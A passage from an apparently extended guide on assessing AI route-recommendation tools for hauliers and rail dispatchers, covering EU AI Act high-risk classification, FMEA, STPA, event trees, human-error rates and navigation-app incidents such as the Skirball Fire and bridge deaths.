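Container screening has no such shortcut, because verifying that an unflagged container is harmless means opening it or repeating the search by another method. In the example, the 990,000 unflagged bookings include 200 dangerous ones, so inspectors would have to open about 5,000 containers for each one they found. Since full verification is not feasible, EASA's reasoning implies that the tool must be shown to work before anyone relies on it.

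### Is a system safe because it only advises?

Defenders of this kind of software often say that a person always makes the decision. There is some truth in this, since an experienced dispatcher may know things that the software doesn't, and people can often keep working when it breaks down.

But the defence assumes that the person would notice that the advice was wrong. The dispatcher who approved the viaduct saw no reason to refuse, and a shipping line that receives no alert has no recommendation to check.

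One way to test the claim is to imagine that the system gives orders instead of advice. If ADA-PMB's choices went straight to the signalling, the interlocking would still keep the trains apart, so most of the protection comes from the interlocking, not the dispatcher. If the haulier's planner sent tankers out by itself, most people would find that unacceptable, because the planner's safety rests almost entirely on the dispatcher. The haulier therefore needs evidence that dispatchers catch dangerous routes in the time they have.

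### What counts as high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act asks different questions. It imposes duties, including human oversight, on systems it classifies as "high-risk". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain the two routes into this class under Article 6:

- **Products (Article 6(1)).** The system is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or is such a product itself, and the product must undergo an assessment by a third party.
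- **Listed uses (Article 6(2)).** The system's intended purpose is one of those in Annex III, which include certain uses in road traffic and employment.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the European Union's definition of "safety component", which matters for both products and road traffic. The definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure endangers people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, convenience, user assistance and the like, but Article 6(1b) brings any such system back within scope if its failure would endanger health and safety.

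A product's name, such as "route optimiser", therefore doesn't show whether it is safety-critical. In an example from the European Commission, software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, whereas software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not. Failure can include wrong outputs, such as a missed detection, as well as breakdowns.

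#### Road traffic and the haulier

Annex III lists safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The European Commission's draft limits this entry to road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems that a member state has identified as critical entities. Its examples of high-risk systems include software that adjusts traffic lights and software that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges. It excludes a system that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes, partly because traffic systems can function without it. Assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, which is similar to the fourth screening question.

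The Commission's examples are not entirely consistent. It excludes tools that only provide information, but includes live translation between a control centre and drivers. Including translation seems sensible, since a mistranslated instruction could cause an accident, but it makes it harder to predict which other tools will count as safety-critical.

The haulier's tanker planner probably isn't high-risk in law, even though a wrong route through a tunnel would endanger people. The haulier manages its own lorries, not road traffic, and the planner is office software rather than part of a regulated product. A road authority's system for detecting when wind makes the viaduct unsafe concerns the same bridge and storm, but it could be high-risk if the authority is a critical entity.

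The shift software is more likely to be covered. Annex III includes systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists task allocation and workforce management among typical high-risk uses. Software that assigns shifts based only on licences and availability may not be covered, but it would be hard to argue that rating drivers by their arrival times is not evaluation.

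If a manager used the route planner for such ratings, the haulier could also take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25 of the Act, this happens when a company changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The European Union now requires the original provider to help the company, for example by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. The provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that the system should not be turned into a high-risk one, so the haulier should check the contract for this.

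The AI Act's classification is necessary, but it can't replace the screening test. A haulier that relied on the Act alone to decide which recommendations need care might examine its rosters closely and hardly look at its tanker routes.

#### Human involvement

A provider can't avoid high-risk status just by requiring a person to approve each output. In the draft, the European Commission treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system's purpose is one of the uses in Annex III. Human involvement can help a provider show that the system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which is one way to qualify for an exemption under Article 6(3). Systems that profile people never qualify for that exemption.

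Some of the European Commission's examples nevertheless give a lot of weight to the person who receives the recommendation. Its page of infrastructure examples excludes a tool that warns electricity grid operators of possible outages. The Commission reasons that the tool only adds to the operators' options, is one safeguard among several, and causes no outage if a warning is false. This reasoning covers false alarms but not missed outages. Operators who depend on the warnings may be less prepared for an outage that comes without one, much like a shipping line that has stopped opening containers.

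The draft also counts an infrastructure system as a safety component only if it directly protects people or property. This is difficult to reconcile with Article 6(1b), which the EU adopted later and under which the only test is whether failure would endanger health and safety. The final guidelines will have to resolve this.

The European Commission's final guidelines on high-risk classification had not appeared by mid-November. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), and Legal 500 still referred to the guidelines as a draft on 12 November. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of the year. Until then, a company should write down the reasons for its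 classification and expect to revisit them.

#### Aviation and other transport products

Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to aircraft, rail systems, marine equipment and motor vehicles, because the laws on these products are listed in Section B of Annex I. For aviation, Article 108 instead amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. In July, the EU extended this requirement to further articles of the aviation law. EASA had already proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, so an airline or an air traffic service should follow EASA's rulemaking rather than wait for the general duties to reach it.

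#### The new dates

The EU postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, since updated), only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

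Under the amended Article 111, the rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A haulier could therefore use the same shift software for years without these duties applying to it. However, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

### European rail and the United States

Annex III mentions road traffic but not rail, and ADA-PMB isn't part of a train or of the signalling. The European Commission's rail example, unlike ADA-PMB, is a system on board a train that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions and derailments. Advice to dispatchers falls mainly under European rail safety law, which requires a railway to assess whether a technical, operational or organisational change is significant for safety. If it is, the railway follows a common method of risk assessment, and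 an independent body checks the work. The criteria for significance include the worst credible result of a failure, given the barriers outside the system, and whether the railway can monitor and reverse the change. These criteria overlap with the screening test, so a railway can use much of the same evidence for both.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's high-risk class. Existing transport rules apply regardless of what software recommends. For example, an airline's captain and dispatcher share responsibility for planning a flight, and a trucking company may not let a driver work while dangerously tired. Trucks that carry placarded hazardous materials must generally avoid crowded areas and tunnels if there is a practicable alternative. These trucking rules govern the trip and don't require the company to test the software that planned it.

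## Analysing how recommendations can fail

The screening test shows that a wrong route for a tanker or high trailer could kill someone, but not how a route comes to be wrong or how often a wrong one would get past both the dispatcher and the driver. For US air traffic services, the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) divides this kind of work into five phases: describe the system, identify the hazards, analyse the risk, assess it and treat it. The haulier can follow the same order. Its team can identify hazards by using failure mode and effects analysis on the parts of the system and System-Theoretic Process Analysis on the decisions. The team can then use an event tree to estimate how many dangerous routes would get through.

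### Failure mode and effects analysis

A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a system, or the people using it, can go wrong. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) produces a table of failure modes with their causes, effects and safeguards. The software company PTC lists the seven steps of the car industry's version. For the haulier they would go like this:

1. Planning and preparation: the team decides to analyse the route recommendation, from the order form to the driver's screen, and to leave out the vehicle itself.
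2. Structure analysis: it lists the parts, such as the height gauge, map, closure feed, travel-time model and solver.
3. Function analysis: it writes down what each part must do, for example "the map gives the true clearance of every bridge".
4. Failure analysis: it considers how each function could fail, then traces the causes and the effects.
5. Risk analysis: it ranks each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A 10 for detection means that the present controls would almost never catch the failure in time.
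6. Optimisation: it chooses improvements and ranks the failures again.
7. Documentation: it records the results and the reasons for them.

Five rows of the haulier's table might look like this, with assumed ranks:

| Failure mode | Cause | Worst realistic effect | Present control | S × O × D | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bridge height | A crew resurfaced the road after the survey | A high trailer hits the bridge | The sign on the bridge | 10 × 3 × 9 = 270 | High |
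| Stale road closure | The feed resends an old list with a new time stamp | A gust overturns a trailer on a closed viaduct | Hourly look at the operators' websites | 10 × 4 × 8 = 320 | High |
| Wrong cargo class | A clerk enters a tanker full of petrol vapour as empty | Fire in a tunnel | The plates on the tanker | 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 | Medium |
| Late update | A closure arrives after the dispatcher has approved the route | The driver leaves on the old route and meets the closure too late | A phone call to the driver | 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 | High |
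| No recommendation | A data feed fails and the planner blocks the route | Late delivery | The dispatcher plans by hand | 5 × 8 × 3 = 120 | Medium |

The gauge at the depot gate doesn't catch the wrong bridge height because it measures the trailer, not the bridge. The age limit on closures doesn't catch the stale list because the list has a new time stamp. Going through the table row by row is a good way to find safeguards that look relevant but don't catch the error.

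The severity in the last row is too low. It should be 10, which would make the priority high. The listed effect, "late delivery", takes only the planner into account. A dispatcher who has to plan several trips by hand on a busy evening may overlook a low bridge, and then the effect is the same as in the first row.

### The trouble with multiplying ranks

The product of the three ranks is the *risk priority number*, and for decades teams used it to decide what to fix first. Quality Digest (2020) gives an example in which two failures of very different severity get the same number. One has ranks of 10, 8 and 3 for severity, occurrence and detection, and the other has 3, 8 and 10. Both products are 240, but the first failure can kill a customer, while the second can only annoy one.

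Ranks only show an order, so an 8 for severity doesn't mean twice as bad as a 4. Multiplying makes sense for quantities such as a probability and a number of deaths, but multiplying ranks can put risks in the wrong order. In the haulier's original table, it puts a late delivery (120) above a tunnel fire (100).

The car industry's handbook dropped the risk priority number on 2 April 2019, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*. Teams now look up an *action priority* of high, medium or low in a table that gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. For a high priority, the team must either improve the controls or write down why the existing ones are adequate. The late delivery and the tunnel fire are both medium, but the handbook also recommends that managers review any high or medium item with a severity of 9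 or 10, so only the fire goes to them. The older practice also required attention to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the risk priority number, so it did not rely on the multiplication alone.

Action priority still depends on someone's estimate of occurrence. If the haulier's team rated the occurrence of a wrong cargo class as 1 instead of 2, the failure's priority would fall from medium to low. This estimate is especially weak for the planner's learned component. Yu and colleagues point out that many AI failures come from inputs that nobody considered in training, so past performance is a poor guide to how often such failures will happen.

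### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A team could fill in a long FMEA table and still miss the viaduct accident, because no part of the system failed. The planner handled its data correctly, but the data did not include the wind or the closure.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every device works as designed, as well as ordinary failures. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the standard introduction, gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The movement of the ferries triggered the devices, and nobody could drive the cars off.

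The team first identifies the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then turns each condition into a constraint. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to machine learning, gives the example of a constraint that the system does not produce faulty information, or warns the user if it does. One of the haulier's constraints would be that no empty high trailer is on the viaduct in gusts above 50 km/h.

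Next the team draws a *control structure*, a diagram of who directs whom and what each of them finds out in return. The haulier's is small:

```
PLANNER ---- recommended route ---> DISPATCHER
        <------ trip details ------    |  ^

|  |
                       approved route  |  |  calls, vehicle position

v  |
                                      DRIVER

|  ^

|  |
                    steering, braking  |  |  road, signs, wind

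v  |
                                      LORRY
```

The planner is placed beside the dispatcher rather than above, because it has no authority over the dispatcher. The route it recommends is information, and the dispatcher's approval is the *control action*. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that beginners often get such distinctions wrong, but say this rarely matters because a later step covers bad information anyway.

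The diagram also has no arrow that brings the dispatcher information about the wind, although the constraint depends on the wind. Just drawing the structure can therefore reveal a missing safeguard before the main analysis starts.

The team then takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. Here they are for one recommendation, the route over the viaduct for an empty high trailer:

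| Type | Unsafe control action | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The dispatcher approves no route at all, and the driver leaves with directions from a phone app | The depot gate stays shut until the vehicle has an approved route |
| Given when unsafe | The dispatcher approves the viaduct while gusts exceed 50 km/h | The approval button stays locked until the dispatcher enters the current gust speed |
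| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The dispatcher approves the viaduct at one o'clock for a trip at three, and its operator closes it at two | An approval expires after 30 minutes |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The approval stays valid after the viaduct closes, and the driver carries on towards it | A closure cancels every approved route over the bridge, and the dispatcher phones the drivers |

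Each entry has to include the circumstances, because "the dispatcher approves the viaduct" is only sometimes unsafe. If it were always unsafe, the planner would not be allowed to suggest it. The last type is meant for actions that continue over time, such as braking, but it applies here because an approval stays in force for a while after it is given.

The same mistake can belong to different types. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) considers a person who can overturn a wrong recommendation but fails to, perhaps because of automation bias, and classes this as an action not given when needed. At the haulier, a route has no effect until the dispatcher approves it, so the mistake is an approval given when unsafe. If the haulier switched on automatic approval, the same inattention would lead to a rejection not given when needed, and the locked button would no longer prevent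 the mistake.

The final step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain why a competent person would do any of these things. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), on a medical robot, lists the causes analysts usually look for with human operators: poor feedback, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and errors in outside information such as procedures. All three could explain the error in the viaduct example. The screen doesn't display wind conditions. The dispatcher knows that the planner now receives closure notices and assumes that it accounts for gusts too. The procedure requires a forecast check every hour, but a squall can arrive in twenty minutes.

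Writing good scenarios takes skill, and two teams may produce different ones. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal method for writing them. It is more repeatable and often reveals flaws that nobody knew about, but it has more steps and rules and takes longer to teach. A haulier with one safety manager will probably do better using the simpler method with the help of an experienced driver.

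### What each method finds and misses

FMEA works well for the data that the planner reads, because each field can be missing, wrong or old, and a team can go through the fields in an afternoon without much training. It works less well when the danger comes from how parts and people interact. *UniSTPA* (2025), a study of self-driving software, traces this weakness to FMEA's assumption that accidents start when a component fails.

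Leveson and Thomas go further, saying that in all comparisons so far, STPA found every cause that the traditional methods found, and many more, while taking less time and money. Leveson developed STPA, so their claim shouldn't be treated as conclusive. *UniSTPA* also finds gaps in STPA itself. Analysts mostly apply STPA to systems already in operation, not to data collection or training, and they treat the learned model as a single black box. The haulier's diagram has both faults. It shows the planner as one word, so it wouldn't prompt the team to ask how many windy days were in the training data.

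STPA also does not show which unsafe actions matter most, and an analysis of a large system can identify many. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) applies the method to electric air taxis, and *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) adds a way to rank the results for the same kind of aircraft. Outside transport, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) includes STPA in the design of an AI tool that helps operators respond to leaks, where it complements the traditional techniques.

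FMEA is weak partly because of what people list in its first column. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, look for failure modes in the exchanges between a person and an AI system instead of in the components. Their example is a hypothetical tool that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. It was inspired by an incident in December 2023, when a controller under a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency.

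For each exchange, Larwood and colleagues ask how accurate the machine's output is and whether its errors follow a pattern. They ask whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. They also ask whether the system reports how uncertain its output is, and whether its performance declines gradually or suddenly near the edge of its design conditions.

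Applying these questions to the landing tool reveals three ways it can fail that have little to do with a wrong answer: the recommended sequence may change too often, the controller may not understand it, or it may take too long to compute. A controller who can't understand the advice may follow it anyway, or may learn to ignore it even when it is right. Two possible causes of these failures are unfamiliar data and the tool's sensitivity to tiny changes in its input.

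The landing tool is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured how often these failures happen. But the same questions are easy to apply to the haulier's planner, which recalculates as traffic changes. Its recommended route could switch between the viaduct and the inland road while the dispatcher is reading it, and that failure belongs in the FMEA table as a sixth row.

A company of the haulier's size could sensibly start with a day of STPA on route approval, where the worst surprises are likely to be, and then use FMEA for the data fields.

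### An event tree

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong and follows it past each safeguard, branching at each one into the cases it catches and those it misses. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 of the planner's recommendations is hazardous. With 100,000 trips a year, that makes 50. If the dispatchers miss 30% of them, 15 reach the drivers, and if the drivers miss 10% of those, an average of 1.5 a year go ahead. Not all of these lead to accidents, since a trailer can cross a windy bridge safely by chance.

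The haulier now considers an automatic check that compares every route with a list of rules on height, cargo and closures before the dispatcher sees it. The supplier says that it catches 95% of hazardous routes. The result depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the planner:

| | No rule check | Independent check | Check that shares a map error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous recommendations a year | 50 | 50 | 50, of which 10 come from the map error |
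| Left after the rule check | 50 | 2.5 | 12 (all 10, plus 5% of the other 40) |
| Left after the dispatcher, who misses 30% | 15 | 0.75 | 3.6 |
| Left after the driver, who misses 10% | 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.36 |

If the check is independent, one hazardous route gets through about every 13 years. If 10 of the 50 hazardous routes come from an error in a map that the check also uses, the check passes all 10, and a hazardous route gets through about every three years, almost five times as often.

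Yu and colleagues call this a common-mode error, a single fault that defeats several redundant parts at once. Their example is a group of AI models that all fail because of the same poor training. A second AI model is therefore a weak check on the first if both learned from the same records.

Buying a better check would hardly help. If it caught 99% of the errors it can detect, instead of 95%, the total would fall only from 0.36 to about 0.31, because the shared map accounts for 0.3. Getting the check's bridge heights from another source would reduce the total to 0.075. The haulier should therefore find out where the check gets its data before paying for a more accurate one.

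The dispatchers may share the error too. The tree assumes that they miss 30% of all hazardous routes, but if they look at the same map, they will miss all 10 routes that the map gets wrong. One of those 10 then gets past the driver each year, which brings the total to 1.06, about 14 times the figure for independent safeguards. The driver may still notice a low bridge if it has a clear sign, since the sign doesn't come from the map.

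The check could also make the dispatchers less careful, because they would see 12 hazardous routes a year instead of 50, and people who rarely find an error tend to look less hard. If the dispatchers' miss rate rose from 30% to 60%, the 0.36 would double.

### Where human miss rates come from

Human reliability methods supply figures such as the 30% in the tree. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, describes the usual procedure. The analyst chooses a general error probability for the type of task, then adjusts it for the people and the conditions. Multiplying the result by how many times a year the task is done gives the expected number of errors per year, so a weekly task with an error probability of 0.01 produces about one error every two years. Two well-known methods are THERP, which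 came from the nuclear industry, and HEART.

In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) simplify SPAR-H, a US nuclear method for estimating the probability of human error, for use in chemical plants. Their version starts with an error probability of 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible, and raises it for lack of practice and for poor conditions. Having barely enough time multiplies the probability by 10, as does high fatigue, such as from a working day of more than 15 hours. A dull task that needs full attention for over 45 minutes multiplies it by 5, and a missing or misleading display multiplies it by 20.

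The practice factor is (250/n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n/1000)², where n is the number of times a year a person does the task, for real or in a drill. For a haulier's dispatcher who deals with a hazardous route ten times a year, the factor is 6.9, which raises the probability to 0.0055. Having barely enough time raises it to 0.055, and dullness then raises it to about 0.28, close to the 30% in the event tree.

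The agreement is partly luck, because another analyst might judge the time to be adequate and get 3%. If the dispatcher's screen doesn't show the wind, the factor of 20 for a missing display raises the result above 5, which is impossible for a probability. This suggests that the haulier shouldn't rely on the dispatcher at all for wind until the screen shows it.

In older nuclear research, which Bridges and colleagues also cite, control-room staff had an estimated 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly if they had 10 minutes, and 99% if they had 40. The haulier's dispatchers have 2.1 minutes per trip. They can spend longer on a doubtful route, but this delays the other routes.

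### How much a human check may count for

Operators of chemical plants and refineries have had to decide how far they can rely on a person to prevent a disaster. The international standard IEC 61511 covers the automatic safety systems in these plants, and guidance on it also covers people who respond to alarms. The standard doesn't apply to road haulage, but its limits on relying on a person are a useful check for anyone including a dispatcher in an event tree.

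The central figure is the *probability of failure on demand*, which is how often a safeguard fails when it is needed. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), normally lets a company claim that an alarm with a human response reduces risk by a factor of up to 10, so the assumed failure probability is at least 0.1. A company that wants to claim more must treat the alarm and the person together as a safety system and meet the full standard. HSE's *Control systems* gives 1 failure in 10 as typical for a well-designed system and 1 in 100 as the best that exceptional care may achieve.

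*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* sets conditions for using even the factor of 10. The person must always be available, have a written and well-practised response, and receive a signal that stands out from all the others. Even the least experienced member of staff must have enough time to respond. The sensor, the alarm, the person and the means of acting must all be separate from whatever caused the problem. If the person is under time pressure, the assumed probability of failure should be higher than 0.1.

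The haulier's dispatchers would struggle to meet these conditions, mainly because no alarm identifies the bad route among the day's 400. The 30% in the event tree reduces risk by a factor of only 3.3, which is within the limit, and the 10% for drivers is exactly at the limit. Bridges and colleagues also rule out counting the same dispatcher twice, for example by adding a second check later in the day, because whatever caused the first mistake, such as tiredness or a wrong instruction, is probably still present.

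For one person checking another's work, the fuel storage report distinguishes four levels of dependence. It gives no probabilities for them, and advises companies to claim nothing when in doubt. The haulier can use the same levels for a person checking the planner:

| Dependence | Meaning in the fuel storage report | Example at the haulier |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | No good reason why the checker would notice the error | The dispatcher looks for low bridges on the planner's own map |
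| High | The checker can work out the answer alone but has a common link or is likely to make the same error | The dispatcher uses another program that buys its bridge heights from the same supplier |
| Moderate | A weak link, or a moderate chance of the same error | A colleague reviews the route after hearing the dispatcher's reasons for it |
| Low | Enough independence, and a check designed to reveal the error | The dispatcher reads the viaduct operator's wind warning before opening the route |

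The credit therefore applies to a dispatcher's check for a specific error, not to the dispatcher in general. The same dispatcher may deserve a factor of 10 for checking wind, once the conditions are right, and no credit for checking bridge heights.

Sometimes it is better not to rely on a person. At Buncefield, a petrol tank overflowed during filling, and an explosion followed. Before the explosion, operators at such sites both controlled the filling and provided the protection against overfilling, as Chambers (2016) describes in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*. Afterwards, the sites added an electromechanical last layer of protection. According to UKOPA (2025), the association of British pipeline operators, the British authorities concluded that this protection should be fully automatic, so that human error could not make both the filling control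 and the protection fail. This is one more reason for the haulier to let software compare trailer and bridge heights.

### Are these figures just guesses?

Estimates of how reliably people respond to alarms vary widely, and some experts dispute whether such estimates are valid. AIChE's *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reported that some companies counted no risk reduction from a person's response to an alarm, while others counted a reduction by a factor of 100. *Operators and Safety Instrumented Functions*, by the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, argues that no single probability can represent human behaviour, because people differ in experience, temperament and how they cope with pressure. Leveson and Thomas argue that a failure rate doesn't apply to people or software, because neither fails at random as a worn valve does.

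Chambers, an engineer at HSE's laboratory, reviewed such studies after Buncefield and found that they often made optimistic claims about people and used data from unrelated situations. The analysts had rarely examined how operators did the task. Chambers also warned that working on the numbers can distract engineers from looking for barriers against the errors.

A company can measure how well its operators respond to problems instead of guessing. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies, where supervisors handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed their response. All 98 tests succeeded, with average times of 2 to 7 minutes against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. This is good evidence that trained people do the right thing once they know about a problem. But because the card told the operators about the problem, the drills didn't measure whether they would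 have noticed it themselves. Noticing problems is the main difficulty for a dispatcher reviewing AI-recommended routes. To measure how often dispatchers do, a haulier would have to hide bad routes among good ones.

Some conclusions also don't depend on the guesses. In the event tree, the shared map error makes the result 4.8 times worse whether dispatchers miss 30% or 80% of hazardous routes, as long as the miss rate is the same in both cases being compared, because it then cancels out. The comparison does depend on how many errors are shared, which the haulier can investigate by tracing where the data comes from. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem, because a manager who approves the planner on the grounds that "the dispatchers will catch it" has implicitly assumed a miss rate close to zero.

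The objection is right about the final figure. The haulier shouldn't tell a regulator that it expects 0.075 dangerous trips a year, as though it had measured that rate, but it can give a range. With the shared map error included and a dispatcher miss rate between 10% and 90%, the range is 0.12 to 1.08 dangerous trips a year, or from about one every eight years to about one a year. If the haulier would accept the planner at the lower figure but not at the higher one, it needs to measure the dispatchers' miss rate before the planner goes live.

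## Testing recommendations in rare and dangerous conditions

The event tree started from the assumption that one recommendation in 2,000 is hazardous. The haulier needs tests to measure the actual rate. Running the planner on thousands of ordinary trips would test it in few storms, fires or road closures, which is when a wrong route is most likely to kill someone.

### Why errors cluster in dangerous conditions

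A learned model fits common situations best because they make up most of its training data. Han, Abdel-Aty and Joo (2026), in *Arterial Network Traffic State Prediction with Connected Vehicle Data*, predicted delays on 1,050 stretches of road in Florida. Their model's average error was 3.3 seconds in normal traffic and 10.7 seconds in abnormal traffic, such as after a crash. The overall error was only 3.5 seconds because abnormal traffic made up just 2.6% of the test data. A buyer who saw only the overall figure would not know that the error was much larger in abnormal traffic.

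Improving a model's average accuracy can make it less accurate in rare conditions. When Han and colleagues added historical traffic patterns to a simpler version of their model, the error fell by about 10% in normal traffic but rose from 11.4 to 11.8 seconds in abnormal traffic, because a crash disrupts the weekly pattern. Training a separate part of the model on abnormal traffic reduced that error to 10.7 seconds. The researchers also left out three days affected by a hurricane, when many recordings were missing. This is reasonable in a study of everyday traffic, but a haulier most needs to know about days like these.

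Hazard reports can come late or disappear too early. McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*, explains that a driver's hazard report on Google Maps normally expires if nobody confirms it. On a road that everyone avoids, there may be nobody to confirm it. McNeal describes the opposite fault, reports that stayed on the map for hours or days after they should have gone. Drivers who keep seeing reports of hazards that no longer exist may stop believing the accurate ones.

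Better data will not help if the planner's objective counts only minutes and money. In the viaduct example, the dangerous route saved 25 minutes. Suppose the gusts had a 1 in 1,000 chance of overturning the trailer, and the haulier put the cost of such an accident at €5 million. The expected loss would be €5,000, far more than 25 minutes of a lorry's time is worth, so a solver that included it would have chosen the inland road. But nobody knows that probability well, and if someone sets it too low, the solver will accept more danger to save time, so a fixed limit on gusts, though cruder, is easier to test.

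Traffic data can also make a dangerous road look attractive, as it did with the viaduct. Google Maps tracks traffic using phone signals, and fewer signals suggest a less used road, according to the BBC's *A fatal car crash in India sparks concerns over Google Maps*. The planner needs other information to determine why the road is empty.

Interference with satellite positioning can create the same false impression. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones. If a planner gets traffic speeds from phones and vehicles, jamming can make a busy road look empty, and spoofing can make its traffic appear on another road. At sea, a false position can make the planner start a route from the wrong place. Testers can simulate these effects by deleting, freezing or shifting positions in recorded data.

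Language models add invented facts, such as a bridge clearance that no one has ever measured, in the same fluent style as real ones.

### Navigation apps in the 2017 Los Angeles fires

In December 2017 the Skirball Fire shut the 405 freeway in Los Angeles. Officials said that navigation apps had routed some drivers into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders, according to LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). Police warned drivers not to rely on the apps to escape the fire. A city councilman made a similar complaint in a motion, according to Orange County Coast.

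There is good evidence that the apps lacked current information. The city's transportation department told LAist that closure reports went through several checks, starting with officers on the ground, before they reached the navigation app Waze. Nobody sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. Waze told Carrier Management (2017) that it had marked about 150 road segments as closed but struggled to keep up because the fires were moving so fast.

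The apps may have directed drivers to burning streets because those streets were empty, but this is less certain. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) cites a Los Angeles Times report that police gave this explanation. LAist calls it only a possibility, and the companies' routing methods are proprietary.

The checks on closure reports prevent false closures but delay real ones. A planner that receives only a list of closed roads can also miss an evacuation zone, because the zone is an area rather than a road.

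### Deaths at broken and closed bridges

Philip Paxson died on 30 September 2022 when his car went off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs, and the State Patrol said neither local nor state officials maintained the bridge (Schoenbaum, 2023, *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge*).

Google's role is a matter for the court. Paxson's family claims in a lawsuit that Google Maps directed him over the bridge, which had collapsed nine years earlier, and that Google had ignored several warnings. The filing includes emails showing that a resident reported the problem in September 2020 and that Google confirmed in November that it was reviewing her report. The emails are good evidence that Google received a warning, but they don't show what was on Paxson's screen that night. Schoenbaum reports that Google told the Associated Press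 it aims to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit.

The family also argues that Google could have noticed from traffic data that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013. Whatever the court decides, if no vehicle has used a road for months, someone should check it before a route planner recommends it.

In 2024, three men died when their car went off an unfinished bridge near Bareilly in northern India. The BBC reports that the bridge had no barricades or signs, and that floods had reportedly destroyed part of it earlier that year. Police believe that Google Maps led the men there. In a complaint, they accused four road engineers and an unnamed Google official of culpable homicide. Google said it was co-operating with the investigation.

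A former Google Maps employee, Ashish Nair, told the BBC that the company prioritizes complaints that involve heavy traffic or come from the authorities, because it lacks the staff to handle the millions it receives. If so, Google is likely to take a long time to correct the map for a broken bridge that local people already avoid. Nair argues that the apps can't be responsible for accidents, since their terms tell users to apply their own judgement. Others blame the government for not closing off the bridge. A barrier would have protected drivers whether or not they used an app, but that doesn't excuse leaving a known error on the map.

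The cause is even less clear in a case from August 2025, when a river in Rajasthan swept a van off a bridge, killing at least three people. NDTV cites police as saying that Google Maps allegedly led the driver onto the bridge, which had been shut for months. But Mathrubhumi reports that police officers nearby had repeatedly warned the driver not to cross. If so, a better map might have prevented the trip, but the driver also ignored warnings that did not come from the app.

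### Two British cases from 2026

In February 2026, an Amazon driver heading for Foulness Island in Essex took a van onto the Broomway, a tidal footpath about six miles long. The Indian Express' *GPS error leaves Amazon driver stranded on Britain’s deadliest tidal path* quotes the coastguard as saying that the path is not for vehicles and that even walkers need a guide. The driver got out safely, but the van stayed on the mud through high tide. Mint's *Wrong turn?* reports that authorities said the driver had followed navigation instructions, and that Amazon was investigating. Testers should include routes like this, where the path on the map is real but is deadly in some vehicles or at some tides.

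Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, reports that in September Google Maps wrongly showed Scotland's A9 as closed and sent drivers onto a single-track country road. The traffic left residents of three Perthshire villages unable to get out. A false closure can therefore be dangerous too, especially if it diverts a high trailer from a main road onto one with low bridges.

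### How many tests are enough

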